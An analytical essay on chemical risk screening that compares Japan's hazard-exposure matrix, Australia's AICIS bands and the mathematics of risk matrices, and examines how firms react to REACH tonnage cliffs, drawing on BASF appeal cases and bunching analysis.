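Officials normally assign a hazard class only to substances in exposure classes 1 to 4, so they had to assess human toxicity for 827 substances, about one in nine. This saves a great deal of work and misses little by the matrix's own standard, because no substance in class 5 can be rated High. But if a badly wrong emission factor puts a substance in class 5, nobody would check how toxic it is.

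Experts can overrule the matrix in either direction. At the November 2025 meeting they gave priority status to hexane-1,6-diyldiamine, which the matrix had graded Low for wildlife. Monitoring at 30 sites had found one where the concentration was about three times the predicted no-effect concentration. One member asked whether a single outlier was enough. Officials replied that there could be similar unmonitored sites, and that priority status requires only that they cannot rule out a risk.

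The experts also gave priority status to a substance that the matrix had graded Medium for health. It reaches the air as fine particles from burning, and its hazard value was 0.00008 milligrams per kilogram a day. Class 2 covers every value up to 0.005, so the class did not reflect that this value was more than 60 times below the limit. The ministries review very low values separately, which makes up for the open-ended class.

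Conversely, the matrix graded four substances High that officials had earlier removed from the priority list after fuller assessments. One was the solvent dichloromethane, which officials kept off the list after finding that its uses, emissions and measured concentrations had not changed much since its removal.

A High grade in Japan mostly leads to more investigation. Firms have to report more detail on where and how they use the substance, and the government may ask them for toxicity data. Officials then assess the risk in stages, using about 6,000 emission factors instead of the simple screening table. The list of these substances had 196 entries in April 2016 and 223 in April 2019, according to *Risk assessment under CSCL in detail* (2019), a presentation by NITE, the government institute that supports the work. By April 2025 it had 221. By then officials had removed 67 substances and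 moved only one into the class that carries restrictions, according to a 2025 progress sheet for Japan's Pharmaceutical Affairs Council. Because so few substances ended up restricted, the screening seems better at deciding what to study first than at identifying what to restrict.

### Australia's exposure and hazard bands

In Australia, a firm must grade a chemical before importing or making it, unless the chemical is on a national inventory and the firm follows the terms of its listing. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Industrial Chemicals (General) Rules 2019* set the grading method, and the Australian Industrial Chemicals Introduction Scheme (AICIS) administers them. Each firm counts only its own volume, as under REACH.

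The firm first multiplies its yearly volume by a factor for the intended use. AICIS's *Industrial Chemicals Categorisation Guidelines* (2026) set the health factor at 1 for cosmetics and a few other products that people put on or in their bodies, and at 0.1 for all other uses in Australia. The environmental factor is 0.05 for paints, plastics and lubricants, 0.4 for textiles, 0.8 for inks, and 1 for laundry products and most cosmetics. A firm that doesn't want to do the calculation can use its full volume.

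For health, the adjusted volume usually determines which of four exposure bands a chemical falls in. Volumes up to 25 kilograms are in band 2, those above 25 and up to 100 kilograms are in band 3, and those above 100 kilograms are in band 4. Band 1 is for small amounts under tight control and for very dilute chemicals that consumers never use. Tattoo inks are always in band 4.

Firms can also reach the lower bands by keeping a chemical's concentration low. According to AICIS's *Step 4.3 Work out your human health exposure band*, a chemical that never exceeds 1% of a product, from import to final use, can be in band 3 whatever its volume. A firm could import tonnes of a chemical in finished hand cream and stay out of band 4, even though low concentration limits only the dose each person gets, not how many people are exposed.

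For health, hazard band C contains the most serious hazards, such as cancer, genetic damage and harm to reproduction. Band B includes skin corrosion, eye damage and allergic skin reactions, and band A includes milder effects such as skin irritation. AICIS's *Step 4.5 Outcome* combines hazard and exposure as follows.

| Worst health hazard | Exposure band 1 | Exposure band 2 | Exposure band 3 | Exposure band 4 |
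|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band C | Low | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Band B | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium to high |
| Band A | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |
| None of these | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

Adding evenly spaced scores for hazard and exposure cannot reproduce the Australian table. Hazard B with exposure 2 lies halfway between hazard C with exposure 1 and hazard A with exposure 3. Both of those are rated Low, so an evenly spaced scale would also rate the midpoint Low, but the table rates it Very low. Compared with such a scale, the table gives higher risk grades to severe hazards at small volumes and lower grades to moderate ones.

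The environmental table has a fourth hazard band, D, for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, warm the climate, disrupt hormones, or are toxic and also persist in the environment and build up in living things. Chemicals in band D are rated Medium to high risk at every exposure level.

The firm then takes the worse of its health and environmental results. A Very low result lets it start without telling the regulator first, though it usually has to file a declaration afterwards. With a Low result, it has to report before it starts. With a Medium to high result, it generally needs the regulator to assess the chemical. Japan similarly gives a chemical priority status if it grades High for either people or wildlife. Taking the worse result, rather than an average, prevents a chemical's safety for people from offsetting its harm to fish.

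### Who has to prove what

In the Australian scheme, a hazard that the firm cannot rule out counts as present. The firm starts with hazard band C and works down, and how far it has to go depends on exposure. In exposure band 1, it can accept a Low health result without examining any hazards. In exposure band 2, it has to rule out everything in hazard band C to avoid Medium to high. In exposure band 4, it has to rule out hazard bands C and B to reach Low, and A as well to reach Very low.

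A firm that brings in no more than 10 kilograms of a chemical a year can usually just report it, provided the firm does not know that the chemical causes cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, and meets some other conditions. A lack of data on these hazards does not disqualify the firm.

The proof required can also be limited. AICIS's *Step 4.4 Work out your human health hazard characteristics* says that in most cases AICIS does not expect firms to have data on the most serious hazards. To rule out cancer, a firm normally checks that the chemical, and in some cases its parent compound, is not on a list that AICIS compiled from international sources. A new chemical that nobody has tested will pass this check. AICIS requires more evidence in a few cases at high exposure. For example, if an organic chemical has several halogen atoms, such as chlorine or fluorine, a firm in band 4 needs animal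 test results on reproductive effects, either for that chemical or for a closely related one.

An AI rule that let developers with few users check their models against a list of known dangerous capabilities would have the same weakness, because such a list is of little use for assessing a new kind of model.

### Chemicals that cannot get a low grade

Some chemicals cannot reach the lower categories, regardless of the rest of the calculation. Most chemicals listed in two treaties on hazardous and long-lasting pollutants cannot use the Very low or Low routes, except for research on up to 100 kilograms a year. The tables also put chemicals with chains of 4 to 20 fluorinated carbon atoms, which include many "forever chemicals", straight into Medium to high, along with insoluble solids that firms deliberately make as nanoparticles.

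Other overrides start at a set volume. Organic compounds of tin are rated Medium to high risk for the environment above 10 kilograms a year, and persistent gases above 100 kilograms. Below those volumes the ordinary table applies, but a tin compound is always rated at least Low risk. Sunscreen filters have the same minimum rating for health. These rules cover types of chemical that the regulator already knows enough about to distrust a favourable score.

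### One chemical, two products

Suppose a firm wants to import 600 kilograms a year of a new additive for factory paints, at concentrations above 1%. The additive causes allergic skin reactions, which puts it in health hazard band B, and it breaks down slowly in the environment. None of the special rules apply.

The health factor for paint is 0.1, so the adjusted volume is 600 × 0.1 = 60 kilograms, which puts the additive in exposure band 3. If the firm can rule out every hazard in band C, the health result is Low. The environmental factor is 0.05, so the adjusted volume is 30 kilograms. Slow breakdown is in the mildest environmental band, A, and if the firm can rule out anything worse, the environmental result is Very low or Low at any exposure. The worse of the two results is therefore Low. The firm has to send AICIS a report before the first shipment, keep within the report's terms, keep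 records and make a declaration every year.

If the same firm imported 600 kilograms for use in a hand cream, again at more than 1%, the health factor would be 1. The additive would be in exposure band 4, where a band B hazard is rated Medium to high. The firm would generally need an assessment certificate before it could start importing. It could avoid needing one by importing no more than 100 kilograms a year, which would bring the health result back to Low.

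## Products, sums, maxima and matrices compared

An aggregation rule is a formula or table that turns several inputs into one grade. The choice of rule determines how far a low score on one input can make up for a high score on another. Japan and Australia use three kinds of rule between them. Japan's matrix works as a sum, Australia's table does not, and both countries then take the maximum, meaning the worse of two results.

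### The formulas

In what follows, *h* is hazard and *e* is exposure, and larger numbers are worse.

The product, *R* = *he*, assumes that harm is proportional to each input. Halving the exposure exactly offsets doubling the hazard, and a low enough exposure can offset any hazard. A regulator who wants hazard to count for more can use *R* = *h*²*e*, where exposure must fall to a quarter to offset a doubled hazard. The product is zero when exposure is zero, which is correct if exposure is a measured quantity, since a poison does no harm if it reaches nobody. But Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, warns against labelling the lowest class 0, because any risk in that class then scores zero, however bad its other ratings are.

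In the weighted sum, *R* = *wh* + *ve*, one step of hazard adds the same amount to the risk score at every level of exposure. One step less exposure offsets *v*/*w* steps of hazard, but the offset is limited because exposure can fall by only two steps on a scale from 1 to 3. A substance that nobody comes into contact with keeps all its hazard points.

The maximum, *R* = max(*h*, *e*), allows no offset, so the nerve poison in its sealed flask and sugar both get the top grade. The minimum, *R* = min(*h*, *e*), gives a high grade only if both inputs are high, so a low score on one completely offsets a high score on the other. REACH applies a test of this kind to older substances in its lowest tonnage band, which requires both a likely hazard and dispersive uses.

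A matrix is a table of grades, *R* = *M*(*i*, *j*), for hazard class *i* and exposure class *j*. A regulator can use it to reproduce any of the rules above, at least roughly, or choose each cell separately, so the extent to which one input offsets the other can vary from cell to cell. With three classes for each input and three grades, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible tables, but only 175 of them never lower the grade when either input rises.

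An override gives the top grade whenever *h* reaches some level *h**, and otherwise leaves another rule in charge. Above *h** exposure offsets nothing.

The rules give different results even for simple cases, such as the poison, the shampoo irritant and a substance that is moderate on both inputs, all scored from 1 to 3.

| Rule | Poison (*h* = 3, *e* = 1) | Irritant (*h* = 1, *e* = 3) | Moderate on both (*h* = 2, *e* = 2) |
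|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum with equal weights | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum with an override at *h* = 3 | Top grade | 4 | 4 |

The moderate substance comes first under the product and the minimum, and last under the maximum. The sum cannot separate the three.

When scores are logarithms, adding them is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, because log(*he*) = log *h* + log *e*. If each class stands for roughly ten times as much as the one below, a regulator should therefore add the class numbers rather than multiply them. In Krisper's example, a car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On four-level scales of amount and frequency, the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4. The plane actually leaks 200 litres a year and the car 26, not the roughly 100 that Krisper gives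 for the car. Adding the scores gives 5 for each, which is still wrong but no longer puts the car first. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 adds its scores for severity, exposure and how well a driver can control the situation, which are all roughly logarithmic, and engineers read the required safety level off the total.

### Changing the labels

If class numbers indicate only order, a ranking should not depend on which numbers a regulator picked. Suppose three classes are labeled 1, 2 and 5, and someone relabels them 1, 4 and 5. Substance A is in the middle class on both inputs. Substance B is in the lowest class on one input and the highest on the other.

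| Rule | Labels 1, 2, 5 | Labels 1, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A 4, B 5 | A 16, B 5 |
| Sum | A 4, B 6 | A 8, B 6 |
| Maximum | A 2, B 5 | A 4, B 5 |
| Minimum | A 2, B 1 | A 4, B 1 |

The product and the sum reverse their ranking, while the maximum and the minimum keep theirs. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, give a similar reversal for averages. They also prove that if a rule has two inputs on the same ordinal scale, and a rise in an input never lowers the result, only four rankings stay the same under every relabelling: by the first input alone, by the second alone, by the larger of the two, and by the smaller.

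The maximum is safe only when hazard and exposure share one scale, meaning someone has agreed that hazard class 2 is as serious as exposure class 2, and so on up the scale. Suppose substance C has hazard 3 and exposure 1, and substance D has hazard 1 and exposure 2. Their maxima are 3 and 2, so C ranks first. If someone relabels only the exposure classes as 1, 4 and 5, the maxima become 3 and 4, and D ranks first. Marichal and Mesiar prove that, without a shared scale, the only rules that survive such relabelling ignore all inputs but one, which they call "dictatorial aggregation".

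This seems to me the most useful result in the theory for anyone designing a grade. The agreement cannot come from toxicology, because it is a judgement about which hazards deserve the same duties as which amounts of contact. A regulator combining AI capability with user numbers would have to make the same kind of judgement.

If hazard *h* and exposure *e* are on separate ratio scales and the result *R* must be on one too, every valid continuous rule has the form *R* = *ah*ᶜ*e*ᵈ, where *a*, *c* and *d* are constants. A sum fails because changing the units can reverse the ranking. A substance with hazard 2 and 10 tonnes of emissions totals 12, while one with hazard 8 and 5 tonnes totals 13. In kilograms, the first totals 10,002 and the second 5,008. Seveso III avoids this problem because its operators add only fractions of a limit, which have no units.

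Relabelling the classes in a matrix cannot change the grades, because nobody does arithmetic on the labels. The designers of a matrix exercise judgement when they set the class limits and choose a grade for each cell, and most criticism of matrices concerns those choices.

### Cox's critique

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines tables that combine the frequency or probability of an event with its severity. A chemical matrix uses exposure instead of probability. The top grade is customarily red, the bottom green and anything between yellow. Organisations use these matrices to assess risks in areas such as terrorism, road building and climate change. Cox tests whether a matrix agrees with a quantitative measure of risk, usually probability times severity.

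Cox sets three conditions. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post on Eight to Late, explains them with proofs. The first, weak consistency, requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green one. This means a red cell and a green cell cannot share an edge. Points of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, *xy* = *n*, while cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so the curve through the middle of a shared edge crosses it. Some points in the green cell then lie just above the curve and some in the red cell just below it. Those green points carry more risk than those red points, which violates weak consistency.

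Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the bottom row and the left column if both axes start at zero. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 1 in three equal steps, and the bottom-right cell is red because its events are severe. An event with severity 0.9 and probability 0.01 falls in that cell and has a risk of 0.009. An event with severity 0.3 and probability 0.3 falls in the green bottom-left cell, but its risk is 0.09, ten times as high.

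The second condition, betweenness, forbids a jump from green to red when both inputs rise slightly. No 2 × 2 matrix can satisfy it, because a line from the bottom-left cell to the top-right cell can pass through the point where all four cells meet. The third, consistent colouring, requires equal risks to have the same colour. No grid can fully satisfy this, because the curves of equal risk do not follow the cell edges, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

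Together the conditions leave one possible colouring of a 3 × 3 matrix with three colours.

| Probability | Severity 0 to 1/3 | Severity 1/3 to 2/3 | Severity 2/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 to 1 | Green | Yellow | Red |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 to 1/3 | Green | Green | Green |

Risk in the left column and the bottom row never exceeds 1/3, while red starts at 4/9, so consistent colouring makes those cells green. Under betweenness, the centre must then be yellow, because a green centre would touch the red cell at its corner. The 4 × 4 version also has a green column and row, with four red cells at the top right. Many organisations would find this hard to accept, because even the most severe events are green whenever their probability is in the lowest band.

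Even this matrix reliably ranks few pairs of risks. If hazards are spread evenly over the square, 43% of random pairs share a colour, so the matrix cannot rank them. Another 44% have neighbouring colours, and the matrix may rank them wrongly. It is certain to rank correctly only the remaining 12%, which pair a red hazard with a green one. According to Cox, typical matrices can in some cases correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of pairs.

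Cox uses the term "range compression" for the loss of detail inside a class. In an example from Cox that Krisper repeats, one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard would arguably put both in its top frequency class, so only the size of each spill affects which machine scores higher. The second machine gets a High score and the first a Medium, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week and the second loses ten.

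Cox also argues that an organisation cannot allocate money well by grade alone. A grade does not show what a control would cost or how much risk it would remove, so fixing three cheap Medium problems may be better than fixing one expensive High one.

### When severe hazards are rare

Cox's most alarming result is that a matrix can do worse than random ranking. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) restates the case, in which frequency and severity are negatively correlated (frequency = *z* − severity). A 2 × 2 matrix rates a hazard Low if both inputs are low, Medium if one is high and High if both are high.

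With *z* = 0.75 and a cut-off of 0.5 on each axis, four hazards might look like this.

| Severity | Frequency | Risk (severity × frequency) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

Both Low hazards are riskier than both Medium ones. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, so balanced hazards are the riskiest here. The matrix nevertheless gives the higher grade to the unbalanced ones. Every Low hazard on this line has a risk of at least 0.125, and every Medium one has less. The matrix therefore misranks every pair of a Low and a Medium hazard on the line, whereas random guessing would rank half of them correctly.

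Negative correlation is probably common, because people work hardest to prevent the most severe harms, as with the explosives that EPA left off its 2012 list. But negative correlation alone does not make a matrix fail, because failure also depends on where the hazards lie relative to the cell edges.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested this on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. They gave each infection a severity score from 10 to 100,000 and multiplied it by the infection's frequency to calculate its risk. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. Yet the matrix, which had logarithmic classes, never placed any of the 12 infections in a lower grade than one with a lower calculated risk. However, its Low grade covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

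Vatanpour and colleagues found an error only after adding four points generated from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these points Medium, though their risks of 0.21 and 0.5 were below the risk of 3 for TT virus, a common and mild infection that it rated Low. The researchers concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case. Twelve infections are too few to show that the problem is rare elsewhere, and the severity scores were judgements.

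### Logarithmic axes and the Japanese matrix

Both inputs to Japan's matrix for wildlife have numerical limits, so we can test it more exactly by comparing its grades with the ratio it approximates, emissions divided by the predicted no-effect concentration (PNEC).

| | First substance | Second substance |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions a year | 990 tonnes (exposure class 3) | 1,100 tonnes (exposure class 2) |
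| PNEC | 0.0101 mg/L (hazard class 3) | 0.099 mg/L (hazard class 3) |
| Sum of classes | 6 | 5 |
| Grade | Medium | High |
| Emissions divided by PNEC | About 98,000 | About 11,100 |

The second substance gets the higher grade even though its ratio is about nine times smaller. Its emissions are only slightly over the 1,000-tonne limit, and its toxicity is near the mild end of its class. The first substance's emissions are just under the limit, and its toxicity is near the severe end of the same class.

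This is close to the worst reversal the matrix can produce, except for substances in its open-ended classes. Each class covers a factor of ten, so the ratio can vary by a factor of 100 within a cell. The ratio can be as low as just above 10,000 for a High grade and as high as almost 100,000 for a Medium grade, so the two grades overlap by a factor of ten. Classes half as wide on the logarithmic scale would reduce the overlap to a factor of about 3.2, but would require four times as many cells.

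A tenfold error is no larger than the safety factor built into a PNEC, which is at least 10. The error still seems avoidable when both figures exist, since officials could divide one by the other and apply a cut-off to the result. However, Horie shows that the matrix also accepts an international toxicity category in place of a PNEC, and officials cannot calculate an exact ratio from a category.

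The matrix also has a High cell in its column for the lowest hazard class, class 4. Cox's proof that High cells cannot appear in the lowest row or column relies on axes that start at zero, so that a curve of very low risk runs through every cell in that row or column. Japan's classes are logarithmic and stop short of zero, so the ban does not apply inside the grid. To be High in hazard class 4, a substance needs emissions above 10,000 tonnes and a PNEC of at most 1 mg/L, so its ratio of emissions to PNEC is always above 10,000. No substance in a Low cell has a ratio above 1,000. Every High substance therefore ranks above every Low one, as weak consistency requires.

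The anomaly returns at the edges of the classes, where a substance can go ungraded while another with a lower ratio of emissions to PNEC gets a High grade. Substances with a PNEC above 1 mg/L or emissions below a tonne fall outside the classes and get no grade. These excluded ranges include zero hazard and zero exposure. A substance with emissions of 50,000 tonnes and a PNEC of 1.1 mg/L has a ratio of about 45,000 and no grade, while one with 10,100 tonnes and a PNEC of 0.99 mg/L has a ratio of about 10,200 and a High grade. Such high-emission cases are rare because few substances have emissions above 10,000 tonnes. A substance with emissions of 0.9 tonnes and a PNEC of 0.000001 mg/L would also get no grade, despite a ratio of 900,000.

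Australia's health table breaks Cox's rule about shared edges more clearly. In exposure band 2, hazard band B gives Very low, while the adjacent band C gives Medium to high. But Cox's proof assumes that hazard varies smoothly across the edge, and these bands contain different kinds of harm, such as skin corrosion in B and cancer in C. The jump is justified if every hazard in band C is far worse than every hazard in band B. The practical danger is that a firm that fails to recognise a carcinogen will grade it two levels too low.

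### Replies and repairs

Critics disagree on how much of this can be fixed. Krisper wants organisations to replace matrices with simulations based on estimated ranges and probability distributions for each input. Cox asks people to use matrices with caution and with "careful explanations of embedded judgments". Vatanpour and colleagues reply that a matrix is useful for starting a discussion and separating high risks from low ones, but that it should inform a decision without determining it.

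The reply is stronger for chemicals than for most workplaces. Cox's benchmark is a correct ranking of every pair, but an agency with thousands of substances mainly needs to know which few dozen to study next. Cox also complains that different users can give opposite ratings to the same risk, because words such as "severe" have no fixed meaning. Japan and Australia limit this problem by publishing tonnage limits, emission or volume factors and lists of qualifying hazards. Krisper's proposal requires estimating a distribution for substances that nobody has tested. That distribution can accurately reflect the uncertainty but may be too wide to decide which duties apply.

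A review in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT found that most of the papers it examined coloured their risk matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Designers can avoid this error by calculating the range of risk in each cell before colouring it.

Logarithmic axes are the simplest repair. Levine (2012) argues in *Improving risk matrices* that they distinguish better between hazards whose risks differ by orders of magnitude. On these axes, curves of equal risk become straight diagonal lines, which a staircase of cells can follow fairly closely. Readers may still misjudge the distances. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* presents a matrix whose cells grow with the risk, a shape the UK government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. In a study, people who used this matrix answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly.

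Taggart and Wilke (2025) make a more thorough attempt for weather forecasting in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. They set three conditions for a matrix of severity and probability. The level must never fall as severity rises or as probability rises, and every cell in the left column and bottom row must get the lowest level. The last condition matches Cox's theorem, for a similar reason. The bottom row includes a probability of zero, so if it triggered a warning for severe storms, a literal reading would keep the warning in force every day of the year. The UK Met Office's published matrix colours some cells in that row yellow, although in practice its forecasters require some likelihood of severe weather before they warn.

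Taggart and Wilke also change how forecasters fill in the matrix. In their example for heavy rain in Sydney, the forecaster gives separate probabilities for more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres in a day, finds the cell for each, and issues the highest warning among them. Each category includes the more severe ones, which can change whether a warning is issued. Suppose one forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and none of anything worse. If the categories were separate and a warning required 10%, only the second forecast would produce a warning. With overlapping categories, the first also produces one, because it gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. REACH has the same weakness as separate categories, because it counts each firm's tonnage separately.

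## Band cliffs and how chemical firms respond to them

Cut-offs between grades also affect how firms behave. A band cliff is a jump in duties when an input slightly crosses a cut-off, and REACH has one at each of its four tonnage limits. A firm that makes 101 tonnes of a chemical a year poses almost the same risk as one that makes 99, but normally only the larger producer must supply the extra studies required in the 100-tonne band. That firm therefore has a reason to make two tonnes less, or to appear to.

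### What crossing 100 tonnes costs

The fee is the smaller part of the cost of moving up a tonnage band. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/864* (2015), a firm moving from the 10 to 100 tonne band into the next one pays €7,827 if it registers alone and €5,870 if it registers jointly. Small companies get large discounts. At the 10-tonne limit, the smallest pay €147, while a large firm pays €2,935.

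Testing costs vary far more, because they depend on which data already exist and how many firms split the cost. Afera, a trade association for makers of adhesive tape, estimates that preparing a whole dossier costs from €1,000 to almost €1 million. The top figure is for a lead registrant, the firm that submits the shared data. That range is too wide to give a typical cost for the step at 100 tonnes, so the example below uses an invented figure.

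Suppose the extra tests cost €300,000, and the firm is the only one that makes the chemical and earns a margin of €1,000 a tonne. The fee brings the total to €307,827, or about €39,900 a year when spread over ten years at 5% interest.

| | 99 tonnes a year | 101 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | €99,000 | €101,000 |
| Yearly cost of the extra duties | €0 | €39,900 |
| Profit | €99,000 | €61,100 |

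The last two tonnes bring in €2,000 and cost €39,900. To find how much the firm would have to sell before crossing paid off, let *L* be the limit, *m* the margin per tonne, *k* the yearly cost of the extra duties, and *q* the volume the firm would sell if there were no limit. Just below the limit it earns about *mL*. Above it, it earns *mq* − *k*. It prefers to stay below whenever *mL* > *mq* − *k*, which rearranges to

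*q* < *L* + *k*/*m*.

Here *k*/*m* is about 40 tonnes, so a firm that could sell between 100 and 140 tonnes earns more by staying just under 100. The range depends heavily on the margin and on how many firms share the testing cost.

| Margin per tonne | Sole maker stays below if it could sell | One of four firms sharing the tests stays below if it could sell |
|---|---|---|
| €200 | 100 to 299 tonnes | 100 to 152 tonnes |
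| €1,000 | 100 to 140 tonnes | 100 to 110 tonnes |
| €10,000 | 100 to 104 tonnes | 100 to 101 tonnes |

A firm is therefore most likely to stay just under a limit when it is the only maker of a cheap bulk chemical, and least likely when it makes an expensive speciality chemical. The calculation assumes every tonne earns the same margin. If the firm has to cut its price to sell more, the range is wider.

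Once a firm has paid for the tests, it cannot recover the money by selling less, so the cliff no longer affects it. But a firm can be above the limit for years without having paid. The German company BASF registered the solvent-like chemical 1,6-dichlorohexane in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band in 2013, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) did not send it a draft demand for missing data until January 2022.

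### Looking for firms just below the limit

If many firms hold back, there should be too many of them just under 100 tonnes and too few just above. Economists call the excess bunching, and they developed ways to measure it mainly by studying income tax. They sort firms into narrow bins by volume and set aside the bins around the cut-off, where behaviour may be distorted. They then fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the remaining bins and extend it across the gap. If *c*ⱼ is the number of firms in bin *j* and *ĉ*ⱼ is the number on the curve, the excess is

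*B* = Σ (*c*ⱼ − *ĉ*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the bins just below the cut-off.

Suppose the curve predicts 40 firms between 90 and 100 tonnes, but there are 64. If the 24 extra firms would otherwise have sold more, about 24 should be missing above the 100-tonne limit. If that gap ends at 140 tonnes and the firms earn a margin of €1,000 a tonne, this implies that they expect crossing the limit to cost them about €40,000 a year.

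Firms' preference for round numbers can produce a spike at 100 tonnes even when no rule applies there. The method's estimate also depends on how many bins the economist excludes. A spike looks the same whether firms sold less, misreported their sales or split into two companies.

There seems to be no published estimate of bunching at any REACH tonnage limit, perhaps partly because the public registration data give bands rather than exact tonnages. A spike at 99 tonnes would be hidden within the 10 to 100 tonne band. In the European Commission's *Monitoring Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), 80 to 85% of respondents reported that REACH had not changed their imports or exports. This is weak evidence against large distortions, since most firms are far from a limit and a firm can cut production without changing its trade.

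American rules on toxic releases have similar cut-offs. Certain facilities must report their releases of any of 581 chemicals, on either a detailed form or a shorter one. In December 2006, EPA raised the thresholds for the detailed form. *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, warned that the change could reduce the information available to many communities. This loss would occur even if no facility changed its operations, because every facility between the old and new thresholds can switch to the short form, and GAO did not measure bunching.

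### Lowering the band after a testing demand

The best-documented response is to declare a lower band when faced with the cost of new studies. ECHA checks some registrations for missing data and sends the firm a draft decision listing the studies it wants. It adopts a final decision after the firm has commented and national authorities have reviewed the draft. The firm can therefore estimate the cost before the decision becomes binding.

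ECHA at first ignored any tonnage change a firm made after receiving the draft decision. Steptoe's *European Chemicals Agency to Consider Tonnage Downgrades After the Draft Decision* quotes a 2019 press release in which ECHA told firms they could not lower their tonnage band retrospectively. ECHA worried that firms would use downgrades to escape their responsibilities.

Two BASF companies challenged this policy. They were the only registrants of a zinc compound, each in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band. ECHA sent them a draft decision on 27 June 2019, and twelve days later both moved down to the 10 to 100 tonne band. They said that they had chosen the higher band based on an optimistic forecast, that production had stayed far below 1,000 tonnes, and that they planned to stop making the substance in 2020. ECHA still demanded the studies for the higher band, including long-term tests on fish and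 a test for genetic damage in live rodents.

The companies won in *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2021). The Board reasoned that a firm's band determines which data it must submit, so a change of band is substantial new information even when it comes late. ECHA could not presume evasion, and could disregard a downgrade only after examining the individual case and finding an abuse of procedure, such as a change with no objective industrial or commercial basis. Two animal-welfare groups, PETA International Science Consortium and Cruelty Free Europe, intervened on BASF's side, and the Board agreed that ECHA's policy might lead to unnecessary tests on vertebrates.

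ECHA then adopted a simpler test. It announced in *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation* (2022) that firms could change band until it had sent them the final decision, but would have to prove their volume. In practice, ECHA accepted the change without asking why if the firm had operated in the lower band during the previous calendar year, and rejected it otherwise.

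This test also failed on appeal. BASF had for years sold more than 100 tonnes of 1,6-dichlorohexane annually to a single customer. In May 2022, four months after the draft decision, it downgraded its registration to a lower tonnage band and told ECHA that the customer had announced it would buy less. ECHA rejected the change because BASF's 2021 volume was above 100 tonnes. *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2024) annulled ECHA's demand for the higher band's data. It held that ECHA should have considered BASF's reasons and its 2022 production, and that ECHA had the burden of proving abuse.

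In a third case, the Board ruled that people's past exposure at higher volumes does not justify demanding the higher band's data either, according to the *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22(1)* (2025) by Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade body. Cefic advises firms to check whether ECHA is evaluating their substances, and treats an evaluation as a cue to move to a lower band if the past year's volume was below the registered one. It also advises them to keep customer orders and production plans as evidence.

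Once ECHA adopts a final decision, a firm can no longer avoid the required tests by cutting or stopping production. The Italian company Polynt had registered a chemical for car cables at more than 1,000 tonnes a year. In December 2017, ECHA ordered a 90-day toxicity study and other tests. Polynt stopped production in 2019, after a fire at a plant led its supplier to stop making a key ingredient, and argued that it no longer had to provide the data. The EU General Court rejected this argument in *Polynt v ECHA* (2024). Otherwise, a firm could sell a chemical for years without the required data and then avoid providing it by stopping production, even though the chemical would still be in the cars.

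That second argument is also a fair objection to the Board's approach to downgrades. If a persistent chemical sold at 300 tonnes a year is still in products and rivers, a fall to 90 tonnes this year does not undo the exposure. The Board answers that the law ties data requirements to the registration as it stands on the day of the decision. That is probably the right reading of REACH, but it means a late downgrade can remove a firm's duty to fill a long-standing gap in its data.

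These cases do not show how often firms game the bands. Twelve days is suspicious, but a draft decision also prompts a firm to look at a registration it may have neglected. According to Cefic, firms have three months to update a registration after reaching a higher band (six if they need to propose tests), but no fixed deadline when volume falls. A firm can therefore stay registered in a high band to leave room for growth, and correct the registration only when that band becomes expensive.

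The Board's test also fails to separate objective commercial reasons from a downgrade "primarily triggered" by the draft decision. The firm in the example is selling 130 tonnes when the draft decision arrives, and the decision itself gives it an excellent commercial reason to cut to 99. If the firm really makes the cut, it is hard to see what it has abused.

### Splitting volume and switching chemicals

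Because REACH counts each firm separately, a corporate group can also stay below a limit by dividing its volume. If two sister companies make 90 tonnes each, neither reaches the 100-tonne band, though a single company making all 180 tonnes would. On the 2015 scale, they would also save on fees, since two joint registrations at 10 to 100 tonnes cost €7,012 in total, compared with €12,501 for one firm registering alone in the next band.

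The zinc compound is a real example of this arithmetic. After their downgrades, the two BASF companies could together have made almost 200 tonnes a year without leaving the lower band. Nothing in the case suggests that BASF had divided production for this purpose, and each company had first registered in the higher band. Splitting production also has costs, because each entity must actually make or import its share and keep its own accounts and customs records. The number of groups that split production this way is unknown.

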